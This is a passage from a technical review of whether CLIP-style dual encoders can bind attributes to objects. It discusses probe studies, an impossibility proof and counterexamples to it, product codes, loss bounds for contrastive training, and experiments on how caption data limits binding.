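Koishigarina and colleagues also trained LABCLIP on COCO without the shuffled captions. This version scored 64% on ARO's attribute swaps, barely better than CLIP, but 69% on SugarCrepe's swaps. More than half of the 12-point gain on SugarCrepe therefore didn't depend on the shuffled captions. Some of it could come from familiarity with COCO, which supplied SugarCrepe's pictures and true captions.

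LABCLIP is also worse than CLIP at recognising single objects. Its ImageNet accuracy is 5 points lower when trained on CC3M and 10 points lower when trained on COCO. The drop comes from changing how captions relate to the image embeddings. The image embeddings themselves are unchanged, so a classifier trained directly on them does as well as before.

### Coloured objects that were missing from training

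The 95% on CLEVR applies to new combinations of familiar objects. A test scene might pair a brown cube with a red cylinder for the first time, but the training scenes already contained brown cubes. When Koishigarina and colleagues used an older dataset that keeps some coloured objects out of training, LABCLIP's accuracy was 1.29%. Retraining all of CLIP gave 0.25%. Once they redistributed the scenes so that every coloured object appeared in training, LABCLIP reached 94.3%.

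Uselis and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They trained a small network to predict CLIP's embedding of a two-object scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested it on scenes made entirely of colour-shape pairs it hadn't seen. Probes on the predicted image embeddings identified the right colours and shapes 97% of the time, but the right objects only 17% of the time. For captions, the figures were 100% and 21%. If CLIP combined "brown" and "cube" by a simple rule, the network should have been able to learn that rule from other objects. CLIP's embedding for each coloured object therefore seems partly arbitrary, so aligning the image and text embeddings for one object doesn't align them for another. Other prediction methods did no better, though CLIP may still follow a rule that none of them could learn.

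CLIP's embeddings contain a readable signal for each coloured object in these small sets, but LABCLIP must be trained on examples of an object before it can use that signal. The claim that CLIP already has all the information for binding is therefore too strong in general.

### Crowded scenes

Two objects are also the easiest case. When Koishigarina and colleagues increased the number of objects in a CLEVR scene from two to ten, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the text probes stayed above 80%. The scoring also gets stricter as objects are added. Because there are only three shapes, a crowded scene can contain several cubes, and a prediction counts as correct only if it includes all their colours.

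They also used a visual search test from Campbell and colleagues. Every picture contains green spheres and red cubes, and half the pictures also contain one red sphere. Since red objects and spheres appear in every picture, the target can be detected only by its combination of color and shape. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes of up to 35 objects. Using CLIP to compare the images with captions did no better than chance, and neither did a classifier on an untrained network.

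A linear classifier could in principle pass this test without binding, by comparing counts. Pictures without the target contain as many red things as cubes, and adding a red sphere makes the number of red things one higher. A sum of concept vectors keeps both counts, so the classifier could subtract one from the other. Detecting one extra object among 35 would require very precise counts, which makes this explanation less likely, but the experiment doesn't exclude it.

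Huang and colleagues measured how much pairing information image encoders retain in scenes like these. Their main experiment uses DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. Like CLIP's image encoder, it produces one vector for each patch of the picture and one, the summary token, for the whole picture. Each test picture has 18 objects, chosen from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes.

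They calculated the binding information $I(O;Z)$ as $H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$, the initial uncertainty about which objects are present minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the representation $Z$. The first term is 39.9 bits, which follows from how they made the pictures. They estimated the second by training probes to predict whether each object was present and adding up the probes' losses. An imperfect probe has a larger loss than necessary, so this method can underestimate the information but shouldn't overestimate it.

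Knowing the colours and shapes present (the feature code $F$) removes 7 of the 39.9 bits, which leaves 32.9 for the stricter measure $I(O;Z \mid F)$. The probes recovered these amounts:

| Input and probe | Binding information | Beyond the features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Summary token, quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Summary token, deep network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
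| All patch vectors, attention | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

The summary token holds less than half of the binding information, if the deep network found nearly everything there was to find. Most of what it holds is quadratic, so a probe has to multiply entries of the vector together to read it. One quadratic probe computes a "red" vector and a "cube" vector from the summary token and takes their dot product to decide whether there is a red cube. It uses the same "red" weights for every red object and does almost as well as a probe with separate weights for each object.

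This doesn't contradict the probe results for CLIP. Once the colours and shapes are known, matching them takes at most one more bit in a CLEVR scene with two objects, but 32.9 bits in a scene with 18. A vector that can hold 13.9 bits of pairing information can hold far more than the two-object scene requires, but less than half of what the 18-object scene requires. The measures also differ, since the CLEVR probes predict the colour of one given shape, while Huang and colleagues' probes have to account for every object in the picture.

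The difference between CLIP and DINOv2 probably matters less. Huang and colleagues tested both on other scenes with seven colours and seven shapes, this time joining the summary token to the average of the patch vectors. CLIP supplied 47.7% of the information beyond the features, and DINOv2 41.8%. On CLEVR scenes, the figures were 68.1% and 61.0%. CLIP's matching score has less information available than these figures suggest, because it doesn't receive the averaged patch vectors.

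Huang and colleagues criticise earlier work on CLIP for relying on linear probes, which can miss most of the binding information. That is a good reason to distrust low scores from linear probes, but not the high scores on two-object scenes. LABCLIP has a similar limit. For a given caption, its score $u\cdot(Av)$ is a linear readout of the image embedding $u$, with $Av$ as the weights. CLIP's ordinary score is also linear in $u$, so neither can use information that requires multiplying entries of $u$ together. If CLIP's embeddings of crowded scenes resemble DINOv2's, where a linear probe found almost nothing beyond the features, no choice of $A$ will recover the pairings. CLIP may do better, since it learned with a linear score.

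The patch vectors retain much more, partly because the objects in these pictures don't overlap, so a single patch often shows only one of them. The attention probe in the last row of the table learns how to weight the patches for each object, and its highest weight almost always falls on that object.

When an object covers many patches, the encoder also has to register that they belong together. Li, Salehi, Ungar and Kording (*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, 2025) found that a quadratic probe can predict with over 90% accuracy whether two patches show the same object. Removing this signal from the network's activations worsened its performance, which is evidence that the network uses the signal. There is no equivalent test for the probe results on CLIP's embeddings.

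The 90% figure is an average over easy and hard cases. According to *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), the signal is strong for neighbouring patches and fades with distance, so it is weaker across large objects. It also links patches from separate objects of the same class more readily than patches from different classes, which could be a problem in a picture of a black cat and a white cat. The signal is about as strong in CLIP as in DINO-type encoders, but it can affect CLIP's matching score only through the single vector for the whole picture.

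## Can one vector per image represent these pairings at all?

One vector can represent which attribute belongs to which object, at least in scenes with a few objects. A few hundred numbers are enough, and small models trained from scratch on artificial data have learned to encode these pairings, even for objects that were missing from their training.

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no model that scores images against captions as CLIP does can represent these pairings with one vector per image. If they were right, retraining could not fix CLIP, and the only remedy would be to give up the single vector. But their proof assumes that a colour changes every object's vector in the same way, which already rules out binding.

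### The impossibility argument

Kang and colleagues don't ask what CLIP has learned. They suppose that someone could give every picture and every caption any vector of length 1, and ask whether any choice would meet four conditions:

1. **Recognition.** A picture of a cube and a sphere must score higher with "cube" than with the name of an object that isn't there. Two pictures of the same object in different colours or places must also be more alike than pictures of different objects.
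2. **Attribute binding.** A red cube and a blue cube must have different vectors, and the red one must score higher with "red". A scene and its colour-swapped twin must also have different vectors.
3. **Spatial relations.** Moving an object, or changing how two objects are arranged, must change the vector. Pictures that share an arrangement must be more alike than pictures that don't.
4. **Negation.** A picture of a cube must score lower with "not a cube" than with other captions, and there are similar requirements for pairs of captions.

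They claim that any choice of vectors that meets the first condition violates every other condition. The argument for attribute binding has two steps.

The first step finds a vector for a picture with two objects. Write $i(\cdot)$ for the vector of a picture and $t(\cdot)$ for the vector of a text. Kang and colleagues look for the vector that is as similar as possible to $i(\text{cube})$ and $i(\text{sphere})$ and as dissimilar as possible to every other object's vector. If the object vectors point evenly in all directions, they add up to roughly zero, and the best choice is the sum of the two objects, rescaled to length 1:

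$$i(\text{cube, sphere}) = \frac{i(\text{cube}) + i(\text{sphere})}{\lVert i(\text{cube}) + i(\text{sphere})\rVert}$$

The second step adds colour. A red cube has to stay close to other cubes, so its vector can be only a small shift away from $i(\text{cube})$. It also has to score higher with "red", so Kang and colleagues make the shift point towards the text vector for "red":

$$i(\text{red cube}) = (1-\delta)\,i(\text{cube}) + p\,t(\text{red})$$

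Here $\delta$ is a small number, and $p$ is whatever makes the length 1. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and "red" is at right angles to "cube", for example, $p$ is about 0.44. They consider objects that are equally similar to a given colour, such as a car and a ball, so $p$ is the same for both objects. Blue has its own weight, $q$. By the first step, the vector for a red cube and a blue sphere is then proportional to

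$$(1-\delta)\,[\,i(\text{cube}) + i(\text{sphere})\,] + p\,t(\text{red}) + q\,t(\text{blue})$$

The vector for a blue cube and a red sphere is the sum of the same four terms (blue, cube, red and sphere) as the vector for a red cube and a blue sphere. The two scenes therefore have the same vector and get the same score with every caption.

### The assumption that carries the proof

The second step assumes that "red" adds the same vector to a cube as to a sphere. A scene's vector is then a sum of concept vectors, which represents the scene as a bag of words. Kang and colleagues call this a "strong assumption", and their four conditions don't require it. A red cube's vector has to lean towards "red", but it may also move in other directions.

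Suppose that each coloured object also has a direction of its own, written $w$:

$$i(\text{red cube}) = 0.9\,i(\text{cube}) + 0.3\,t(\text{red}) + 0.32\,w_{\text{red cube}}$$

All these directions are at right angles to one another, and the squares of the weights add up to 1 (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.10), so the vector has the right length. If we build the other three coloured objects in the same way and combine two of them as in the first step, the scene and its twin differ only in their $w$ terms. Their cosine is 0.9, so they no longer coincide. If the word "cube" has the same vector as a picture of a cube, and likewise for "sphere", these vectors meet the requirements for recognition and for attribute binding. If each full caption also has the same vector as its picture, the picture scores 1 with its true caption and 0.9 with the swapped one, a binding margin of 0.1. This takes eight directions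 (two for shapes, two for colours and four for coloured objects), while even a small CLIP model's vectors have 512 entries.

Kang and colleagues model an extra term only as random noise. In their simulations, the cosine between the vectors for a scene and its twin stayed at about 1. The proof still fails, because their condition requires only that the two vectors differ, and a cosine slightly below 1 is enough. Random noise also poorly models a term that is the same whenever a red cube appears.

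CLIP is a counterexample to Kang and colleagues' conclusion. If the two scenes had the same vector, no probe could recover the colour of the cube from it, yet Koishigarina and colleagues' probes nearly always did. Kang and colleagues also conclude that retraining CLIP or multiplying its vectors by a matrix cannot help, but LABCLIP's matrix helped with familiar objects. Kang and colleagues' own retrained models stayed near chance, but those tests measured spatial relations rather than attributes.

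### Comparing every word with every patch

Kang and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on their proof. They keep CLIP's vectors for every patch and every token, rather than one vector per picture and one per caption, and calculate the cosine between each token and each patch. For a picture cut into 196 patches, plus the summary token, and a caption of up to 30 tokens, this gives a grid of 30 by 197 numbers. A small convolutional network, a type often used to recognise local patterns in images, then turns the grid into a single score.

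The position of a number in the grid carries information that a single vector may lose. Each column corresponds to an image patch and each row to a word in the caption, so the scoring network can check whether "red" and "cube" produce matching patterns across the same patches. Kang and colleagues found that a word often has low similarity to the patches that show its object, and they left the network to learn this reversal. They also replaced the rows for words such as "left of", which match nothing in the picture, with fixed random numbers that identify each word.

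They froze CLIP and trained only the scoring network, on about 20,000 examples. One version learned from computer-made scenes and the other from COCO photographs. The three attribute tests gave these results:

| Model | CLEVR-bind | Natural Colors | ARO attribute swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP | 20.2% | 63.1% | 61.8% |
| NegCLIP | 21.8% | 79.2% | 72.4% |
| Word-by-patch score, computer-made scenes | 31.0% | 93.6% | 60.9% |
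| Word-by-patch score, COCO photographs | 39.9% | 95.7% | 68.1% |

The method improves results, but unevenly. On CLEVR-bind, which uses captions that name one coloured object in a computer-drawn scene, the better version still chooses the wrong caption most of the time. On ARO, it does better than CLIP but worse than NegCLIP, which was trained on similar swaps. The method helped more with spatial relations, raising accuracy on the WhatsUp test from 30.5% to 63.7%.

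Accuracy also depends heavily on the small network that reads the grid. When Kang and colleagues replaced it with a small transformer, WhatsUp accuracy fell to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The new score is also worse at recognising single objects. On Flowers102, a test of flower species recognition, the COCO version reached 43.7% accuracy, compared with CLIP's 67.7%. A search engine that used this score would have to store 197 vectors per image and run the scoring network on every comparison.

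### Vectors that meet the requirements

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026), a preprint, replies to Kang and colleagues with a general construction. Lo reduces the problem to two requirements. Each image must score higher with its own caption than with any caption of a different scene, by some fixed margin. It must also score higher with the name of every object it contains than with the name of any object it doesn't, which is the first part of Kang and colleagues' recognition condition.

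Both can hold at once. Lo first places the object names so that, for any small group of objects, some vector has a higher score with every name in the group than with any name outside it. That vector can always change slightly without losing this property, so our picture and its twin, which contain the same two objects, can have different vectors from the same region. Each caption then gets the same vector as its picture, so a picture scores exactly 1 with its own caption and less than 1 with any other, including the swapped one. With vectors of length $N$ and more than $N+1$ objects to name, this works only for scenes of up to $N/2$ objects. CLIP's vectors have 512 entries, so the limit is 256 objects, far more than any caption mentions.

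This construction proves only that suitable vectors exist. It is a lookup table that assigns a vector to every scene in advance, with no rule for computing one from a new picture. It also leaves out Kang and colleagues' requirement that pictures of the same object resemble each other. Lo suspects that this requirement could conflict with recognition when scenes contain many objects, but leaves the question open. The eight-direction example above meets the requirement, but only for two shapes and two colours.

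Because the basic requirements are compatible, any proof that dual encoders can't bind attributes needs a further assumption. The simplest is that a caption's vector represents only a bag of words, which makes the binding margin exactly zero. Lo regards this assumption as the core of Kang and colleagues' argument and the geometry as secondary.

### Adding products instead of words

The eight-direction example needs a separate direction for every coloured object, which becomes impractical when there are thousands of them. A cheaper way to get a vector for each pairing is to multiply the colour's vector by the shape's, entry by entry. This operation is written $\odot$. Lo analyses codes of this kind, whose entries are all plus or minus one, and four entries are enough to show how they work. Let

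$$\text{cube} = (1, 1, -1, -1) \qquad \text{sphere} = (1, -1, 1, -1)$$

$$\text{red} = (1, 1, 1, -1) \qquad \text{blue} = (-1, -1, 1, -1)$$

Adding the four concept vectors gives $(2, 0, 2, -4)$ for both "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere".

Now multiply each colour by its shape before adding:

| | First object | Second object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | $(1, 1, -1, 1)$ | $(-1, 1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, 2, 0, 2)$ |
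| Blue cube, red sphere | $(-1, -1, -1, 1)$ | $(1, -1, 1, 1)$ | $(0, -2, 0, 2)$ |

The two sums are at right angles, since $2 \times (-2) + 2 \times 2 = 0$. If pictures and captions use the same code, our picture has a cosine of 1 with its true caption and 0 with the swapped one, so the binding margin is 1. The scene's vector is still a plain sum, but it distinguishes the two captions because it adds up pairings rather than words.

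The order of the objects still makes no difference, so "a blue sphere and a red cube" gets the same vector as "a red cube and a blue sphere". We want this, because the two captions mean the same thing.

Longer vectors don't need hand-chosen entries. Lo proves that if each entry is randomly plus or minus one, the binding margin in a scene with $k$ objects is close to $2/k$. In simulations with 4,096 entries, the margin averaged 0.9995 for two objects, 0.4999 for four and 0.2493 for eight. The length needed for a reliable margin grows with the square of the number of objects but only with the logarithm of the number of colours and shapes. Kang and colleagues observed a similar decline in CLIP. The more labelled objects a COCO photograph contained, the lower its similarity to the name of any one of them, and beyond six to eight objects the similarity was no higher than for pictures of random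 noise.

The product code has its own weakness, because a product doesn't resemble the vectors that went into it. In the example, the picture's vector $(0, 2, 0, 2)$ has a dot product of 0 with "cube" and −4 with "sphere", although the picture contains both shapes. In Lo's simulations, the code almost never ranked all the objects in a scene above all the absent ones. Adding the shape's own vector to each product solves this but halves the binding margin, from $2/k$ to $1/k$. A single vector can therefore support both recognition and binding, but there is a trade-off between them.

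### Keeping similar captions close together

People searching for pictures expect captions with nearly the same meaning to return nearly the same results. A swapped caption has exactly the same words as the original, so a model that keeps similar captions close together may also keep these two close. Lo works out how far this could limit binding.

Let $u$ be the picture's vector, $v$ the true caption's and $v'$ the swapped caption's. Since $u$ has length 1, the binding margin $M = u\cdot(v - v')$ can't exceed the distance between the two captions. Now take a caption that names the same things without pairing them, such as "a photo of a cube and a sphere, red and blue", and call its vector $r$. Suppose that both captions have a cosine of at least $1-\delta$ with $r$. The squared distance from $v$ to $r$ is $2 - 2\,v\cdot r$, which is then at most $2\delta$, and the same holds for $v'$. Each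 caption is within $\sqrt{2\delta}$ of $r$, so

$$M \;\le\; \lVert v - v'\rVert \;\le\; 2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

This holds for any image encoder, any number of dimensions and any training method.

Lo measured both distances in the text encoders of 18 models, using 675 caption pairs built from ten objects and six colours. In a small CLIP model, $\delta$ averaged 0.112 and the limit averaged 0.94, but the two captions in a pair were only 0.24 apart, about 25% of the limit. The lowest percentage was 24.8%, for ALIGN, another dual encoder, and the highest was 34.9%, for NegCLIP. Training on swapped captions had moved NegCLIP's caption pairs further apart, to 0.32, with almost no change in $\delta$. Lo attributes the models' current limitations to their training objective and how they combine words, rather than to the need to keep similar captions together.

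That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of reference caption. The midpoint between $v$ and $v'$ favours neither pairing, and we can compute it from the list of words alone by writing out both captions. If we use it as $r$, Lo's formulas put the small CLIP model at 99.8% of its limit. Lo excludes this choice because the bound then only restates the distance between the captions. But the 99.8% result means that the 25 to 35% figure describes the models' distance from one rather awkward wording, and Lo has not yet reported results for a second one.

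The distance between the two captions needs no reference point, and it seems to matter. Lo ran 14 models on 4,757 SugarCrepe items and sorted each model's items by this distance. Accuracy rose from 58% for the closest tenth of caption pairs to 93% for the furthest. Attribute swaps had an average distance of 0.305, compared with 0.410 for replaced attributes. Some of this pattern probably has a simpler cause, because replacing a word moves the caption further but also introduces something that isn't in the picture.

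A large distance isn't enough either. Across the 14 models, average distance had almost no correlation with accuracy on swaps (−0.15). The image encoder also has to store the pairing in a matching direction.

### Nested descriptions

Some scenes have several levels, such as a room with two tables, two boxes on each table, and two objects in each box. Lo extends the product code to such scenes by building the vector from the bottom up. At each level, the code multiplies each part's vector by a vector of +1s and −1s for its role, such as "first box", then adds the results and rescales the sum to length 1.

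Suppose that two objects in one box trade places. If each level combines $b$ parts, the box's cosine with its original falls by $2/b$, since two of its parts have changed. The box is only one of the $b$ parts of its table, so the table's cosine falls by $1/b$ of that amount, and the same happens at every level above. After $D$ levels, the difference between the original and the altered scene is

$$m(D) = 2\,b^{-D}$$

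With two parts at each level, this comes to 1 for a single level, 0.5 for two and 0.25 for the room with tables and boxes. Vectors of limited length also have some accidental similarity, typically about 0.044 for vectors with 512 entries. Lo sets the threshold for reliable detection at ten times that, or 0.44. By this standard, a vector the size of CLIP's can register a change two levels down but not three.

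Lo proves the formula exactly only for the ideal case in which unrelated parts are at right angles. The version for vectors with a finite number of entries depends on an estimate of how evenly the vectors stay spread over their entries as levels are added, which Lo proves on average but not with high probability. In simulations with 65,536 entries, $m(D)\,b^{D}$ stayed within 0.014 of 2, consistent with the formula.

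The formula covers only codes built in this recursive way, and nobody has shown that CLIP uses one. A caption about a red cube and a blue sphere has a single level, so the depth limit can't explain why CLIP fails on it.

### How CLIP builds a scene from objects

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely real embeddings match such sums. To estimate the vector for "red cube", they averaged CLIP's embeddings of all two-object scenes that contained a red cube. They then tried to reconstruct each scene's embedding by adding the vectors of its two objects.

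On PUG:SPARE, the renderings of coloured animals, these sums accounted for 84% of the variation among CLIP's image embeddings when each object had a separate vector for each of the two positions. The same method accounted for 53% in an untrained network. For CLIP's caption embeddings, the figure was 92%.

Adding or subtracting object vectors also changes which objects an embedding represents. Uselis and colleagues took the embedding of a CLEVR scene, subtracted the vector of one object and added the vector of another. The result was always closer to the embedding of the intended scene than to that of any other scene. When the object vectors came from pictures of single objects, this was true 97% of the time. Subtracting the vectors of both objects from image embeddings reduced a probe's accuracy at naming the objects from 96% to 1%, while subtracting the wrong objects' vectors had little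 effect.

The first step of Kang and colleagues' argument is therefore roughly right about CLIP, since a scene's embedding is close to the sum of its object vectors. The second step, which treats a coloured object as just a colour plus a shape, is wrong. If it were right, vectors for single concepts would reconstruct scenes as well as object vectors do. On PUG:SPARE, concept vectors accounted for 71% of the variation among image embeddings, compared with 84% for object vectors. For captions, the figures were 84% and 92%. Most of what CLIP's embeddings contain behaves like a bag of words, but a smaller part depends on the pairing. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the concept vectors from image embeddings, a probe could still name the objects 85% of the time.

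Uselis and colleagues found no simple rule that predicts this smaller part for new objects. A formula that multiplies concept vectors also failed, with accuracy near zero. They suggest that CLIP's image and text encoders disagree because each has in effect memorised its own vector for every coloured object.

### Models that learn to bind from scratch

Uselis and colleagues trained their own dual encoder to find out whether any could do better. Each object in their artificial scenes had two or three properties, such as colour and shape, each with a fixed number of possible values. One transformer encoded scenes of up to two objects, and another encoded queries, which named either a single value or a whole object. Each produced a single vector of 512 entries. Scoring and training were much like CLIP's, but the wrong answers included objects made by swapping values between the scene's two objects.

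They kept some objects out of training and built the test scenes entirely from those. To pass, a model had to rank the objects that were present above the ones produced by a swap. Recognising single values was easy and took few training objects. Binding took more, and then improved sharply:

| Possible objects | Share needed in training for reliable binding |
|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% |
| 2,500 or more | about 30% |

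With 125,000 possible objects, accuracy was below chance when training included 30% of them and nearly perfect at 40%. As the number of possible objects grows, the share needed in training falls, but the number needed does not. For example, half of 400 objects is 200, while 30% of 2,500 is 750.

The models that succeeded had learned a simple rule. Even small networks could predict their embeddings for new objects, which no network managed for CLIP. To see what kind of rule it was, Uselis and colleagues fitted three formulas to the embeddings. For a scene with colours $c_1, c_2$ and shapes $s_1, s_2$, all three start from the plain sum $a_{c_1} + a_{s_1} + a_{c_2} + a_{s_2}$, where $a$ is a learned vector for each concept. They differ in what they add to it:

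| Formula | Added term |
|---|---|
| Sum only | none |
| Product within each object | $g_{c_1}\odot g_{s_1} + h_{c_2}\odot h_{s_2}$ |
| Product across the scene | $g_{c_1}\odot g_{s_1}\odot h_{c_2}\odot h_{s_2}$ |

Here $g$ and $h$ are further learned vectors, one set for the first object and one for the second. The sum alone identified the concepts but not the objects. Both products could identify new objects, and the product across the scene did best, especially when there were many possible objects. Across about 500 models trained with different settings, those better at binding new objects tended to fit the formula with the product across the scene more closely.

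So the successful models multiply concepts, as in the four-entry example, but somewhat differently. Lo's code multiplies within each object and ignores the objects' order, whereas the best-fitting formula combines the two objects and depends on which comes first. This formula describes the embeddings well, but other formulas might fit just as well, and it doesn't show how the transformer computes the embeddings.

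These models are very different from CLIP. In the main experiments, each "picture" was a list of symbols that stated each object's properties in order and marked where each object began and ended. A model that works from such a list doesn't have to find the objects or decide which pixels belong together, and real images may cause trouble at those steps. Uselis and colleagues report similar results for scene encoders they trained on images, some noisy or partly hidden, but these scenes were also artificial.

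The training data was also unusually favourable. Every property had a short list of values, all combinations were equally likely, and swapped objects appeared among the wrong answers. In web captions, some pairings are common and others rare, and there is no fixed list of possible objects, so we can't say when a model has seen 30% of them. Uselis and colleagues know of no dataset of real photographs with every combination their method needs, so the thresholds can't be applied to CLIP's training data.

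## Why does contrastive training reward binding so little?

Contrastive training rewards binding very little because a model rarely needs it to find the right caption. CLIP has to pick each picture's caption out of a batch of captions from the web, and nearly all the wrong ones mention objects or attributes that aren't in the picture. A model can reject those by checking which objects and attributes are present. It has to match attributes to objects only when everything in a wrong caption is also in the picture.

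How often this happens depends on what people write in captions. In experiments on artificial data, models that had scored near chance on swapped attributes learned to bind almost perfectly when the captions changed but the loss stayed the same.

### Finding captions after scrambling them

Yuksekgonul and colleagues made this argument in the paper that introduced the ARO test. They studied retrieval, in which a model must find a picture's caption among all the captions in a test set, or a caption's picture among all the pictures. They used 5,000 photographs from COCO and 1,000 from Flickr30k, and counted how often the right answer ranked first or in the top five.

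They then scrambled the test sets. In some runs they rearranged the words of every caption, both correct and incorrect. One method moved only the nouns and adjectives, turning "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" into "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". In other runs they cut every picture into four rows, four columns or nine squares and shuffled the pieces. Most models' accuracy fell only marginally under any of these changes.

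Shuffling the nouns and adjectives is the best evidence about binding, because it attaches attributes to the wrong objects and the models still find the right picture. Shuffling the pictures is weaker evidence, because a red cube that falls entirely within one piece keeps its color.

CLIP's training is also a retrieval task, in which the model matches images and captions within a batch instead of a test set. Yuksekgonul and colleagues infer that a model can do well in training without learning to bind, and that training therefore does little to encourage binding. Their experiment used models that had already been trained, so it supports the first claim more directly than the second.

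### How much binding lowers the loss

Lo quantifies the incentive with a simplified version of contrastive training. The model receives a picture, its true caption and one wrong caption. If the true caption scores higher by $m$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. A tie gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.693, and a large lead gives a loss close to zero.

Now take any model that binds, and make a bag-of-words copy of it by giving each caption the average score of all captions that mention the same concepts. Lo proves that the copy's loss is higher by at most

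$$(\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$$

The terms are:

- $\pi$ is the probability that the wrong caption is a deliberate swap of the true one. In ordinary training it is zero.
- $\pi_{\text{impl}}$ is the probability that a caption drawn at random happens to mention the same concepts as the true one.
- $\Delta$ is a lead that the true caption always has over captions with different concepts.
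- $R$ is the most that two captions with the same concepts can differ in score for one picture.

The proof has two cases. If the wrong caption has the same concepts as the true one, the copy gives both the same score, so its loss is $\log 2$. The original model's loss is at least zero, so the copy's loss exceeds it by at most $\log 2$. If the concepts differ, averaging changes each score by at most $R$, so the true caption still scores higher by at least $\Delta - 2R$ and the copy's loss is at most $e^{-(\Delta-2R)}$.

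If one wrong caption in a million is a swap, and we ignore the last term for now, binding can lower the average loss by at most $0.693 \times 10^{-6}$. Learning which concepts are in the picture can lower it by almost 0.693, a million times as much.

CLIP compares each picture with 32,767 wrong captions, so a swap is more likely to appear among them. If one wrong caption in a million is a swap, about 3.2% of pictures would have at least one in their batch. If each of those pictures added $\log 2$ to a bag-of-words model's loss, binding would reduce the average loss by about 0.022 per picture. That is still small, but over 30,000 times the reduction with a single wrong caption. Lo has not extended the proof to this case.

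Lo also calculates how much the loss rises if a model binds attributes backwards, scoring every caption as if its attributes had been swapped. On a swap, the model's binding margin changes from $m$ to $-m$, and the loss rises by exactly $m$, because $\log(1+e^{m}) - \log(1+e^{-m}) = m$. Averaged over training, the increase is about $\pi$ times the average binding margin. With one swap in a million and an average margin of 2, that is 0.000002. Small accidents of training could therefore leave a model below chance on swaps with almost no increase in loss.

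Lo points out that a model with unlimited capacity and the lowest possible loss does bind. The theorem shows only that this model's advantage over a bag of words is tiny, and it doesn't determine which solution training will find.

To check the formulas, Lo simulated two-object scenes built from six objects and four attributes, and varied $\pi$ from 0 to 0.5. Both penalties rose linearly with $\pi$. After a correction for the captions with different concepts, the penalty per swap was 0.476 for the bag-of-words copy (predicted 0.477) and 1.943 for the reversed model (predicted 1.949). Lo wrote these scoring rules by hand, so the simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show what a network would learn.

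The last term is the weakest part of the bound. In the one-in-a-million example, it is smaller than the first term only if $\Delta - 2R$ is above 14. That lead has to hold over nearly every caption with different concepts, but web collections contain many captions that fit the same picture almost equally well.

Lo also assumes that each caption describes its whole scene. Suppose the caption for our picture of a red cube and a blue sphere is only "a red cube", and the batch also contains "a blue cube". The two captions mention different concepts, so the first term of the bound doesn't count this comparison. But the picture does contain something blue, so a model that only lists what is present can't choose between them. Incomplete captions could therefore reward binding more often than exact swaps do. But if people nearly always mention the cube, a model can choose correctly without binding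 both colours to their shapes, by representing the cube's colour and ignoring the sphere.

A stronger reward for binding helps somewhat. Lo reports that a companion manuscript under review, *It is the code, not the pooling*, varied the share of swaps among the wrong captions in training on COCO. Accuracy on swaps rose from 62% with no swaps to 70% at the highest share, and ordinary retrieval stayed about the same. We would expect a much larger gain if a missing reward were the whole problem.

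### Which captions teach a model to bind

In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) kept the contrastive loss and changed the data. Their pictures show one or two handwritten digits on a black three-by-three grid. Each digit has a colour, size, rotation and thickness, and may be swollen or fractured. Each caption lists some of these attributes before the name of each digit.

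Researchers trained small CLIP models from scratch and tested them on captions with one attribute swapped, where chance accuracy is 50%. They excluded items on which the model didn't recognise the attribute, so a low score means a binding failure.

To make their artificial data realistic, Gurung and colleagues labelled 100 picture-caption pairs from CC12M, a web dataset. About 95% of the pictures showed several objects, and captions mentioned about 60% of the objects in a picture. Most objects had no attribute in the caption, so they set the average to 0.57 attributes per object. About 90% of the pictures had a salient object, one that stands out from the rest. In the artificial data, the salient digit is in the centre and the caption always names it first.

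In the ideal data, every picture has two digits, every caption describes both with an average of 3.5 attributes each, and neither digit is salient. The last column averages all six attributes:

| Training data | Batch size | Vector length | Colour | Rotation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 16 | 32 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 51.9% |
| Realistic | 256 | 32 | 51.1% | 53.6% | 52.2% |
| Realistic | 16 | 256 | 50.6% | 51.7% | 53.1% |
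| Realistic | 256 | 256 | 54.7% | 74.0% | 59.0% |
| Ideal | 16 | 32 | 94.7% | 92.4% | 82.8% |
| Ideal | 256 | 256 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.1% |

With realistic data, a larger batch or a longer vector alone made almost no difference, and using both helped mainly with rotation and size. With ideal data, even the smallest model learned to bind most attributes. Uselis and colleagues also got small models to bind by training them on data with enough coverage, but they included swapped objects among the wrong answers, while Gurung and colleagues' ideal data had no deliberate swaps.

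Adding swaps to the realistic data helped less than changing the data. Using swapped captions as extra wrong answers raised the average from 51.9% to 66.9%, and also adding hard negative images raised it to 69.1%.

Gurung and colleagues also started from the ideal data and made one property realistic at a time:

| Property made realistic | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8% |
| Captions describe both objects 60% of the time | 83.9% |
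| 95% of pictures have two objects | 81.6% |
| 90% of pictures have a salient object | 57.4% |
| Captions give 0.57 attributes per object | 55.2% |
| All four | 51.9% |

Leaving the second digit out of 40% of captions did no harm. This fits the example of "a red cube" and "a blue cube", where binding is still useful with an incomplete caption as long as the model can't predict which object the caption will describe. When one object is salient, the model can predict this, and accuracy falls by 25 points. Gurung and colleagues suggest that salience may be the main obstacle, but sparse attributes did slightly more damage in their results. A caption that gives a colour for only one of its objects has no second colour to swap.

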